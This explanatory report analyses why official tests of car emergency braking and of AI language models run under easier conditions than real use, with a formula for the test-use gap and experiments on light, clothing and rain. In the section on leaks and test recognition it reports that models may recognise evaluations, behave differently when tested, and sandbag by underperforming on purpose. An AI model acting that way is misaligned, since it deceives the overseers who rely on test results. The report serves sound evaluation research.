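# Official AI evaluations run under easier conditions than real use

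## What it means for a test to be easier than use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tests whether cars brake by themselves for pedestrians. In daylight, a 2022 Nissan Altima going 25 mph braked in time to avoid a dummy adult crossing its path, and IIHS rates its daytime pedestrian braking "Advanced". In the dark at the same speed, according to IIHS's *2022 Nissan Altima*, the car slowed by only 3 mph on low beams and 4 mph on high beams before it hit the dummy, and IIHS rates its night braking "No Credit".

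A test is easier than use when the system fails less often under the test's conditions than under the conditions of use. Conditions of use include light and weather, how people word their requests to a chatbot, and whether they understand its answers. A test can cover only some of these conditions. Favourable conditions are those in which a system looks safer or more capable than it is across all its conditions of use, and a test that includes too many of them gives too low a failure rate. The test-use gap measures this error as the failure rate in use minus the failure rate in the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "evaluation gap", for the difference between how AI models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world.

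### Which evaluations count as official

An evaluation is official here if other people rely on its result without repeating it. This includes regulators' tests before sale, certificates from inspection bodies, and consumer ratings, which have no legal force but influence what people buy. For example, IIHS's *Ranks of TOP SAFETY PICK winners swell as automakers improve headlights* (2022) lists the Altima among 65 models that won the institute's highest award in February 2022. The award required a good result in pedestrian braking, which IIHS then rated only in daylight. It added a night test to the award's requirements in 2023.

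AI developers run much of the official testing of their own products. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main evidence. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, becomes official once somebody bases a decision on the score. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), uses scores this way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the European Union's AI Act. A developer that signs it must normally bring in independent outside evaluators for its riskiest models. It may skip them if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, and part of the proof is that the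 new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks.

### The formula

Let c stand for a condition, such as an unlit road at night. Write p(c) for the share of use that falls under that condition, q(c) for its share of the test, and r(c) for the rate at which the system fails there. The list of shares is the condition mix, and a test is representative when its mix matches that of use. Each failure rate is then a weighted average, and the test-use gap is the difference between the two averages:

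$$\text{gap} = \sum_c p(c)\,r(c) - \sum_c q(c)\,r(c) = \sum_c \big(p(c) - q(c)\big)\,r(c)$$

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and brakes without the driver. Suppose half of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in daylight, where its AEB fails 5% of the time. Another 20% happen on lit roads at night, where it fails 10% of the time, and the remaining 30% happen on unlit roads at night, where it fails 60% of the time. The official test runs only in daylight.

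| Condition (invented figures) | Share of use | Share of test | Failure rate | Share difference × failure rate | Share of use × excess over the test's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 50% | 100% | 5% | −2.5 points | 0 points |
| Lit night | 20% | 0% | 10% | +2 points | 1 point |
| Unlit night | 30% | 0% | 60% | +18 points | 16.5 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |

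The failure rate is 5% in the test and 22.5% in use, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. The last two columns have the same total because the share differences add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every failure rate doesn't change the sum. The last column better shows how much each condition contributes to the gap, because it compares each condition with what the test led people to expect. By that measure, unlit night accounts for 16.5 of the 17.5 points.

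This kind of gap arises only when the mix of conditions in the test differs from the mix in use and the failure rate varies with the condition. If automatic braking failed in 5% of encounters whatever the light, a daylight-only test would be adequate. Leaving out a rare condition also usually changes the measured failure rate little. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gives a similar reason for dropping one scenario, a child who darts out between parked cars, from the night test, explaining that few child pedestrians die at night.

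If r(c) counts failures per encounter, p(c) must be a share of encounters. IIHS reports that three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night, and its *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night. These figures show where the harm occurs, which is a good reason to test in those conditions. But they cannot replace p(c), because deaths already reflect how often drivers and braking systems failed and how fast the cars were going.

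There is also an assumption in the formula that is easy to miss, namely that the failure rate under a given condition is the same in the test as in use. The IIHS night test takes place on dry pavement, with less than 1 lux of surrounding light, about what a full moon gives. An unlit road in heavy rain is "night" too, and the braking may well fail more often there. One remedy is to divide the conditions more finely, so that dry night and wet night each have their own line. The other is to let the two rates differ and add a term for it:

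$$\text{gap} = \sum_c \big(p(c) - q(c)\big)\,r_{\text{test}}(c) + \sum_c p(c)\,\big(r_{\text{use}}(c) - r_{\text{test}}(c)\big)$$

The first sum is the effect of the difference in the mix of conditions between the test and real use. The second covers everything that makes a system behave differently in a test than in use even when the conditions are nominally the same.

### Missing conditions, rare conditions and chance

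A test can underrepresent unlit roads by including too few runs on them or none at all. If the invented test had 200 runs, with 180 in daylight, ten on lit roads at night and ten on unlit ones, it would show about 16 failures, or 8%, which is still far below 22.5%. But about six of the ten unlit runs would have failed, and an analyst who knew the mix of conditions in use could reweight the results to bring the estimate close to the truth. The estimate would be rough, because six failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate on unlit roads anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With no unlit runs, the analyst would have no unlit results to reweight. Coverage, the share of the conditions of use that a test samples at all, is therefore distinct from balance.

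Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, express this distinction mathematically for AI benchmarks. The condition they consider is question difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark score is the model's average performance across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level. They use "measure mismatch" for cases where these weights differ from the ones that matter to the person reading the score, and "coverage gap" for a range of difficulty with no questions. They prove that when a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest coverage gap, the benchmark can miss the improvement completely, and running the same questions more times does not help. The proof concerns progress in training, but the same reasoning applies to failures, which a benchmark can also miss if they occur only within a coverage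 gap.

The same researchers examined 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions are so tightly clustered that spreading them evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the scale. This clustering is a sign of strong hidden weighting, but it doesn't measure the gap between test and use, because an even spread is only a neutral default for when nobody knows the real mix.

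More testing reduces chance error but not the error that comes from testing under easier conditions, and people often confuse the two. If five of 100 daylight runs fail, the true daylight failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. If 500 of 10,000 fail, the range shrinks to between 4.6% and 5.4%. The larger test is still wrong about use by the same 17.5 points, because all the extra runs took place in daylight. If anything, it is more misleading, because the narrow range can make people more confident in the result.

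Kaur distinguishes these as "statistical sufficiency" and "distributional validity" and works out what a perfect safety result shows. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 independent test prompts, one can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. The result sets no limit on the harm rate for other kinds of prompts. The harmful behaviour could be confined to requests that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of real use, and the test result would be the same. Applying the result to real use therefore requires an assumption about how the two sets of prompts are related, and that assumption has to be justified.

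### Leaks, test recognition and stress tests

Several other faults make test results too good or hard to interpret, and their remedies differ. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that test questions can leak into a model's training material, either directly or as close paraphrases. The model then does well on those questions but no better on similar ones. A leak changes the failure rate within each condition, even if the condition mix is exactly right, so it belongs in the second sum of the longer formula. The European Commission's Code makes a similar distinction. It lists keeping test data out of training under "internal validity", the accuracy of a result within the test setting. An unrepresentative condition mix is a failure of "external validity", which is whether the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside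 the test.

A product that recognises a test also belongs in the second sum. The classic example is engine software that switches to a cleaner mode during a laboratory emissions check. Language models can do something similar without being programmed to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish evaluations from ordinary use and may behave differently in them. They also report that some models have underperformed on tests in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't always change what the model does. When it does, matching the test's other conditions to those of real use is not enough, because being tested is itself a condition that affects the result. Test conditions can also be easier than real use without the product recognising the test or anyone acting in bad faith. The Altima's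 braking, for example, performed in the daylight test as it normally does in daylight.

Evaluators deliberately make a stress test harder than typical use to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. In the invented example, a test run entirely on unlit roads would show a failure rate of 60% and a gap of minus 37.5 points. Quoting 60% as the car's failure rate would be as wrong as quoting 5%. *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, is a stress test for language models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) classes it as a measure of a particular tail of hard cases and recommends reporting it separately from average performance.

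Many safety benchmarks for language models are stress tests too. Kaur compared the prompts in two of the best known, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is not necessarily a defect. Kaur notes that a set of hostile prompts can differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, as its designers want, but that nobody outside the companies has a large enough collection of real attacks to check whether it does.

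Passing a test made of hard prompts shows that a model is safe on easy ones only if the hard prompts cover the cases where the model fails. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that when a red team (a group of people who act as attackers) finds nothing, the risk may still be high, particularly if the team had little time or limited access to the model.

### When a weak performance looks safe

In tests of dangerous capabilities, "favourable" conditions are the ones that are hard for the model. These tests check whether a model could, say, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon, and the reassuring result is that it can't. A model with poor tools, a tight time limit or a small computing budget will succeed less often, so it will look safer. In the formula, the "failure" counted in r(c) is the model's success at the dangerous task. The same small budget would be unfavourable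 in a test of a commercial coding assistant, where the buyer wants the model to succeed.

Kapoor and colleagues describe how such underestimates happen. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, can fail at something within its abilities because it meets a CAPTCHA, hits a request limit or gets stuck on a clumsy button. A person misusing the model would deal with the CAPTCHA and carry on. Benchmarks also tend to use small budgets, because nobody can repeat expensive runs hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent build and publish one simple iPhone app, and a project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $20,000 on having agents write a compiler.

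The average over use is also the wrong summary here, and the definition fits this case least well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model completes a break-in exercise in 2% of attempts with an hour and no tools, and in 40% with a week and a full toolkit. If one user in a thousand works in the second way, the average success rate is 2.04%, and a test under the poor conditions has almost no test-use gap. Yet that user may be the only one who intends harm, and people who intend harm choose their conditions. The relevant p(c) is therefore the mix of conditions among plausible attackers, or simply the conditions used by the most capable of them. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success under generous conditions shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how reliably the model does it.

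Developers that sign the European Commission's Code undertake to minimise "under-elicitation", the failure to bring out what a model can do, by adjusting tools, computing time and prompts. They are to match the resources of people who might misuse the model, which makes the evaluation a stress test, and the setting in which they expect customers to use it, which makes the evaluation more representative. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers already do some of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices, records flexible limits on output length in cyber tests, and results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

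### A fair test quoted too widely

A narrow test is not necessarily a bad one. If a delivery firm sends out its vans only by day, the mix in use is 100% daylight, so the invented 5% is the right figure for that firm and the gap is zero. If a dealer quotes the same 5% to someone who drives home on unlit roads, there is a gap, even though the car and the test have not changed. The test-use gap therefore depends on both the result and the claim someone bases on it, and p(c) is undefined until it is clear whose use the claim is about.

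Engineers of automated driving call the stated scope the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a system is meant to work. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this scope is part of the claim, not a qualification to add afterwards, and that extending a conclusion beyond it requires further evidence. They apply the same argument to any deployed AI system, whose results hold for particular users, environments and conditions.

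By this standard the Altima's daytime rating was accurate, but its award implied more than the test had shown. When IIHS announced the February 2022 winners, it referred to the "vehicle-to-pedestrian" evaluation without saying that the test took place in daylight, and its president said the awards helped buyers find cars that would protect them. IIHS already knew of the problem. Three weeks earlier, its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) had reported no benefit from such systems on unlit roads at night, and IIHS announced a coming night test in the same release as the awards. In August 2022 it published night ratings for 23 vehicles. Of the 19 that had one of the top two daytime ratings, eight dropped to "Basic" or "No Credit" at night.

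## What official test protocols include and leave out

The written rules of a test are the easiest place to look for favourable conditions, because they have to state what testers may and may not do. Car safety organisations even specify the permitted wind speed. People who build tests for language models rarely define conditions so closely, so the evidence for those tests is in how the builders choose questions and what kind of user they have in mind.

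### Dry roads and clear air

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates new cars in Europe, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, both have detailed rules for testing automatic emergency braking. The European rules are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The American ones are in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a legal minimum for new cars and light trucks. The government's online code of regulations carries its text as eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. These are the main limits on conditions:

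| Condition | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | "No precipitation shall be falling"; no visible moisture on the road | No testing "during periods of precipitation"; dry road |
| Fog | Visibility above 1 km | No testing when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility |
| Wind | Below 10 m/s | At most 10 m/s with a car ahead, 6.7 m/s with a pedestrian |
| Temperature | Above 5°C and below 40°C | 0°C to 40°C |
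| Daylight | Above 2,000 lux, even, no strong shadows | 2,000 lux or more |
| Sun | No driving towards or away from it in direct sunlight | No driving within 25° of its direction, or directly away from it, when it is under 15° above the horizon |
| Darkness | Some pedestrian tests | Some pedestrian tests, at 0.2 lux or less |
| Road | No large cracks, dips or manhole covers near the test path | No debris, loose pavement or large cracks |
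| Surroundings | Nothing that could disturb the sensors within 5 m of the path; no bridges or signs overhead | Nothing within 7.4 m of the path; no bridges or signs overhead |

Both protocols therefore exclude rain, wet roads, fog and the glare of a low sun. The cars are also in good condition. Euro NCAP's laboratories use new tyres and, if the manufacturer asks, first drive the car for up to 100 km on ordinary roads to calibrate its sensors. NHTSA tests with original tyres, clean sensors and warm brakes.

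Test conditions can vary more within these limits than the table suggests. NHTSA may pick any permitted temperature, any phase of the moon and any speed within a test's range, and the car must not touch the target. Manufacturers asked for leeway, such as a pass for succeeding on five runs out of seven, but NHTSA (2024) refused. Euro NCAP is more forgiving. If a car does worse than its manufacturer predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. FMVSS 127's pass mark is demanding, but it applies only to dry roads, and its strictness does not make up for leaving out wet ones.

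FMVSS 127 also requires emergency braking for vehicles ahead to work at any speed up to 145 km/h (90 mph), well above the speeds NHTSA tests. But this requirement applies only under the same conditions as the tests, so the standard as worded does not require manufacturers to make the braking work in rain.

In the same reply to manufacturers, NHTSA called its testing environment "idealized" and acknowledged that real driving varies in ways it cannot test efficiently through a safety standard, which by law must be practicable and objective. It tries to account for that variability when it estimates the rule's benefits. Euro NCAP gives some credit for performance in rain and fog, based on manufacturers' own road data rather than its own tests.

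Crash records give a partial picture of how often the excluded conditions come up. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule of May 2024, reports that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes happened in clear weather, so up to 28% happened in weather the test leaves out. The lighting condition excludes more fatal crashes, because NHTSA tests braking for a car ahead only in daylight, when only about 51% of fatal rear-end crashes happened. The daylight share was 74% for rear-end crashes that caused injuries, so the test looks more adequate for injuries than for deaths. These figures are all shares of crashes, but the formula for the gap requires shares of encounters.

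### Which pedestrians the tests include at night

The case for testing in the dark is strongest for pedestrians, because 77% of pedestrian deaths and about half of pedestrian injuries happen in dark conditions, according to the final rule. FMVSS 127 therefore requires night tests in three situations: an adult crosses from the right into the middle of the car's path, stands in the road, or walks along it in the same direction as the car. NHTSA runs each test with low beams and again with high beams. Its test road can have at most 0.2 lux of light, compared with 1 lux in the IIHS night test.

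FMVSS 127 tests three other situations only in daylight: an adult running across from the left, an adult crossing from the right whom the car would strike near its right-hand edge, and a child coming out from behind parked cars. Euro NCAP tests the running adult and the hidden child at night too, so night tests of those two are technically possible and leaving them out is a choice. That choice can be sensible, as it was when IIHS dropped the hidden child from its night test.

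Euro NCAP also awards separate points for day and night in its tests with pedestrians crossing or walking along the road, so the detailed scores could show that a car brakes well for pedestrians only in daylight. The total shows this less clearly, because night tests account for only three of the 48 points in the standard frontal-collision tests, which also cover cars, motorcycles and cyclists. A car must show some reaction to a crossing pedestrian at night to score any points, but beyond that minimum, poor night performance lowers its total only slightly. Whether three points is too few depends on how often these encounters happen in the dark and how much weight a death should have.

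The American night tests are not yet mandatory. According to the eCFR, most new vehicles must comply from September 1, 2029, and small manufacturers have an extra year. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, which would move the main one to September 1, 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal is formally published. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final version.

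The agency's reason was that emergency braking in its preliminary tests of 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A daylight test at moderate speed would not have revealed this. The car industry has also challenged the standard in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in April 2026, in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

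### A driver who brakes on time

Test protocols rest on assumptions about people as well as weather. FMVSS 127 is meant to reduce crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all. With a stopped car as the obstacle, NHTSA tests at 10 to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver. It also tests at 70 to 100 km/h, but in those tests it uses the pedal to brake moderately about one second after the car's collision warning. Between 80 and 100 km/h, the test therefore covers only drivers who respond promptly to the warning.

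Euro NCAP makes a similar assumption in some of its tests. When the test car approaches a stopped car at 60 to 80 km/h, the manufacturer can choose to have Euro NCAP assess the warning instead of the automatic braking. A robot then brakes 1.2 seconds after the warning sounds. This fixed delay is a reasonable way to make runs comparable, and many drivers may well react in that time. But someone looking at a phone may take longer, and someone asleep may not brake at all. The test leaves out these drivers, who most need the car to brake by itself.

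In an earlier American arrangement, 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the market promised in 2016 to make low-speed emergency braking standard by September 2022. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had such a system. But according to the NHTSA rule, the vast majority of crashes causing death, injury or property damage happen above 25 mph, faster than the speeds the promise covered. A buyer who knew that a car met the commitment would still not know how well it braked at those higher speeds.

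### How benchmark builders choose their questions

Language model benchmarks have no equivalent of the 10 m/s wind limit. Their conditions are mostly a by-product of where the questions come from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of this so far. The team searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed 46,114 articles to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Then 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, its tasks and its scoring method.

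Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used a complete real-world task, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain language. About a third used partly real tasks, such as shopping errands collected from real people but carried out on a mock website. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. A constructed task isn't necessarily easier than a real one, but researchers have to show how the two are related. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

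How the builders picked their questions matters more for the mix of test conditions. They relied entirely on readily available data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, which means defining the full range of possible questions and drawing from it by chance. This is the most direct way to make a test representative, provided that the range reflects real use.

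Bean and colleagues give an example of how convenient data can make a test easier. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from old AIME papers inherits those numbers. A good score on it would not predict how well a model handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers, where language models can struggle. The advantage to models is unintentional, because the questions were written as a fair test for students and only later reused to test models.

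Exams also seldom ask the same question in different wordings. Small changes in wording can make language models fail, which is less of a problem with people, and an exam used as a benchmark misses these failures. Bean and colleagues recommend adding such variations.

The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The review also covers only academic papers up to 2024, while many of the tests that companies and regulators rely on in 2026 are newer or unpublished. Its figures therefore describe common practice among benchmark builders more than any particular test used in an official decision.

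The people who write a benchmark's questions can also narrow what it covers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, which found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places. If a model knows less about other places, its average score on such a benchmark will overstate how well it works for users who live there, because few of the questions cover those places.

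### The imagined users of a safety test

AILuminate, a standard test from the industry consortium MLCommons, checks whether AI systems give hazardous responses. The paper on its first full version, *AILuminate* (2025), describes 1,000 prompts for each category of hazard, all in English, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese versions planned. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and publishes a tenth of a similar practice set. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but outsiders can then judge the mix of prompts only from the published sample.

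The prompts represent two kinds of user, both either malicious or vulnerable. "Naive" users ask directly for something hazardous, while "knowledgable" users know a little about AI safety and might, for example, pretend to be safety researchers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, lists three kinds of user: a typical adult who isn't trying to provoke an unsafe answer, a malicious adult, and an adult at risk of harming themselves. The last two don't know how to get round a model's safeguards. The paper leaves sophisticated attackers for later work.

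A score on AILuminate's first full version could therefore overstate the danger of everyday use and understate the danger from skilled attackers. Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't trying to get a dangerous answer, so the failure rate on these prompts is probably higher than the rate across all conversations. A determined attacker would know more tricks than either of the two imagined users. The test is also only in English, and a model's safeguards might work less well in Hindi.

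### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach from FMVSS 127. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and education, to train and test them on data that are sufficiently representative and that take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the systems are meant to be used. This comes close to requiring a representative test. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Branford and Kraft interpret as a requirement to benchmark them.

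Neither article sets specific test conditions comparable to weather limits. The Act ties its requirements to the system's intended purpose, which the developer defines, so they depend largely on how the developer describes the setting and which conditions it considers relevant. By contrast, the American braking standard is specific enough that anyone can check whether a test track was dry, but a manufacturer can meet every condition in it without learning how its car brakes in the wet.

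### Why the rules alone cannot give the size of the gap

A protocol gives only one of the three quantities in the formula for the test-use gap. For wet roads, it gives their share of the test, which is zero. Calculating how much leaving them out improves the result also requires knowing what share of real encounters happen on wet roads and how often the braking fails there. Some rules may even make the test harder than real use. The American night tests take place in near-total darkness, and a car may do better on a street with lamps.

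The cars with top daytime ratings from IIHS in 2022 had all taken the same daylight-only test, but only some of them did badly at night. A buyer could not have found out which ones by reading the daytime protocol.

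## Experiments that change light, weather, clothing or camera angle

Repeating a task with the same system and only one physical condition changed is the most direct way to measure the effect of darkness or rain. If a car stops for a dummy in one outfit but hits it in another, at the same speed, on the same road and in the same light, the clothes made the difference. These experiments measure how the failure rate, r(c) in the formula, changes between conditions.

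### Four outfits under three levels of light

IIHS varied clothing and street lighting in an experiment published as *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore all black, all white, black trousers with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips along its limbs and joints. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing, and federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

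The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it once, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux. This is how much speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average, using low beams:

| Car and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
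| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the strips at any light level. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), the research paper behind the IIHS release, reports that the Subaru's single collision made up 2% of its trials. That implies roughly 50 runs per car, or about four for each combination of clothing and light. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table, but it is very unlikely to explain the zeros for the strips, which both cars recorded at all three light levels.

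The effect of clothing also depended on the light. On an unlit road, the Honda failed to slow for either black or white clothes, but at 10 lux white clothes made a large difference. The Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothing in the dark, but worse at 20 lux. Testing the jacket at only one light level would have given a misleading result. The "condition" in r(c) therefore has to be a combination of clothing and light level, such as a reflective jacket on an unlit road.

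The Honda held an "advanced" rating from IIHS's regular night test, and the Subaru held the top rating, "superior". IIHS had not rated the Mazda at night. The dummy in the regular test always wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a good rating is evidence about pedestrians in dark clothes. Clothing cannot fully explain the Honda's 84%, though. On low beams with no street lighting, the car didn't slow for the dummy in all black either, which is close to the standard outfit. High beams raised its speed reduction for that dummy from nothing to 40%.

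Nobody has established why the strips caused two of the three systems to fail. The strips are placed on the joints because human drivers quickly recognise their moving pattern as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' hardware may be inadequate, or that their detection software may be unable to cope with variations in how pedestrians look at night. The Subaru's results show that a car already on sale could handle nearly all the same combinations.

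Road workers often wear strips in a similar pattern, but usually on orange or yellow clothing, which IIHS did not test. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation whose roadside crews wear such clothing, came closer to testing what road workers wear. It announced its track tests in *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025). Four cars approached a robotic adult dummy at 25 mph, by day and by night, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. By day, high-visibility clothing did not make the cars perform worse, and they avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy wearing it. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The cars avoided 60% of night collisions overall, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests, so results from older models may not hold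 for new ones.

### Water on the windscreen

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in simulated rain. Researchers fitted cars with a nozzle that sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen, and ran the wipers. Each car approached a stationary dummy car at 25 mph and 35 mph. The spray runs came straight after the dry ones so that the sun would be in nearly the same place. AAA reported collisions in 17% of spray runs at 25 mph, against none in the dry, and in 33% at 35 mph, against 17% in the dry.

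The individual runs tell a different story from these averages:

| Collisions | Dry, 25 mph | Spray, 25 mph | Dry, 35 mph | Spray, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Simulated rain raised the average collision rate only because of the Toyota, which hit the target in five of six runs with spray and none of eight dry runs, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The Buick and the Hyundai together had one collision in 16 spray runs and two in 16 dry runs, so there is no sign that the water affected their braking.

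The 17% collision rate is also slightly too low because it counts all 12 planned runs. AAA cancelled the Toyota's last two runs at 25 mph after two crashes, to avoid damaging the car. Two collisions in the ten runs that took place is 20%, and the two cancelled runs were the ones most likely to end in a collision.

The spray impaired lane keeping more widely than braking. When drivers loosened their grip on the wheel at 45 mph, cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 spray runs. A Volkswagen Tiguan did so in all four of its runs. AAA left this car out of the braking results because its emergency braking relies on radar alone, and the spray reached only the windscreen. A dirty windscreen had little effect. AAA stamped a mixture of dirt and insect particles onto the glass around the cameras and recorded no collisions at either speed.

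The spray reproduced only one part of driving in rain. The road was dry, so the tyres had full grip, and the air between the car and the target was clear. Real rain would probably make stopping harder. But a litre a minute through a nozzle has no obvious equivalent in millimetres of rainfall per hour, so the spray could be harsher on a camera than an ordinary shower. Some test sites now produce rain over a stretch of track. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a way to judge how credible such rain is and lists several of these sites, including the CARISSMA facility, which can reach about 104 mm/h. AAA's 2025 tests varied light and clothing but not rain, so AAA's rain results still describe 2020 models.

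### The best detector in daylight was the worst on a rainy night

Researchers can also test the detection software by itself, which lets them compare more systems under identical conditions. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, filmed a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that make rain. They changed the weather and the light but kept the track and the targets the same. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain. Pilot runs had shown that the poncho also made the dummy easier to see, so they kept it on for the dry runs too.

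Their measure is the distance at which a detector remains reliable. Each detection gets a score, y, which multiplies the software's confidence by how closely its box fits the real object. The reliable distance is the farthest distance x at which the score is likely enough to clear a threshold:

$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y > y_{\text{thres}}) > p_{\text{thres}}\}$$

A braking system for pedestrians might accept a low threshold, because missing someone is worse than a false alarm. To compare detectors overall, the researchers averaged the distance over many values of both thresholds. These are the averages, in metres, for detecting the car:

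| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Between a clear day and a rainy night, Deformable DETR went from best to worst of the five detectors, and GLIP went from worst to best. Someone who used a clear-day test to choose among them would have picked the one least suited to a rainy night. This is a more serious problem than an inflated score, because a buyer could still trust the ranking if every detector lost the same share of its range in bad conditions.

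Rain by day shortened the reliable distance by between 7% and 45%, depending on the detector. Changing day to night, with the rain still falling, shortened it by a further 12% to 93%. The experiment included no clear night, so the effect of darkness without rain is unknown. The rainfall rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 64 mm/h in one place and as 20 and 40 mm/h in another. Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose detectors without further training, not the software in any production car, so the distances are a poor guide to what a particular car can detect.

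### When the weather is not the only thing that changes

Most bad-weather studies use existing road footage because test tracks are expensive. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera-based object detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. Average precision, a standard accuracy score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 0–3% in fog.

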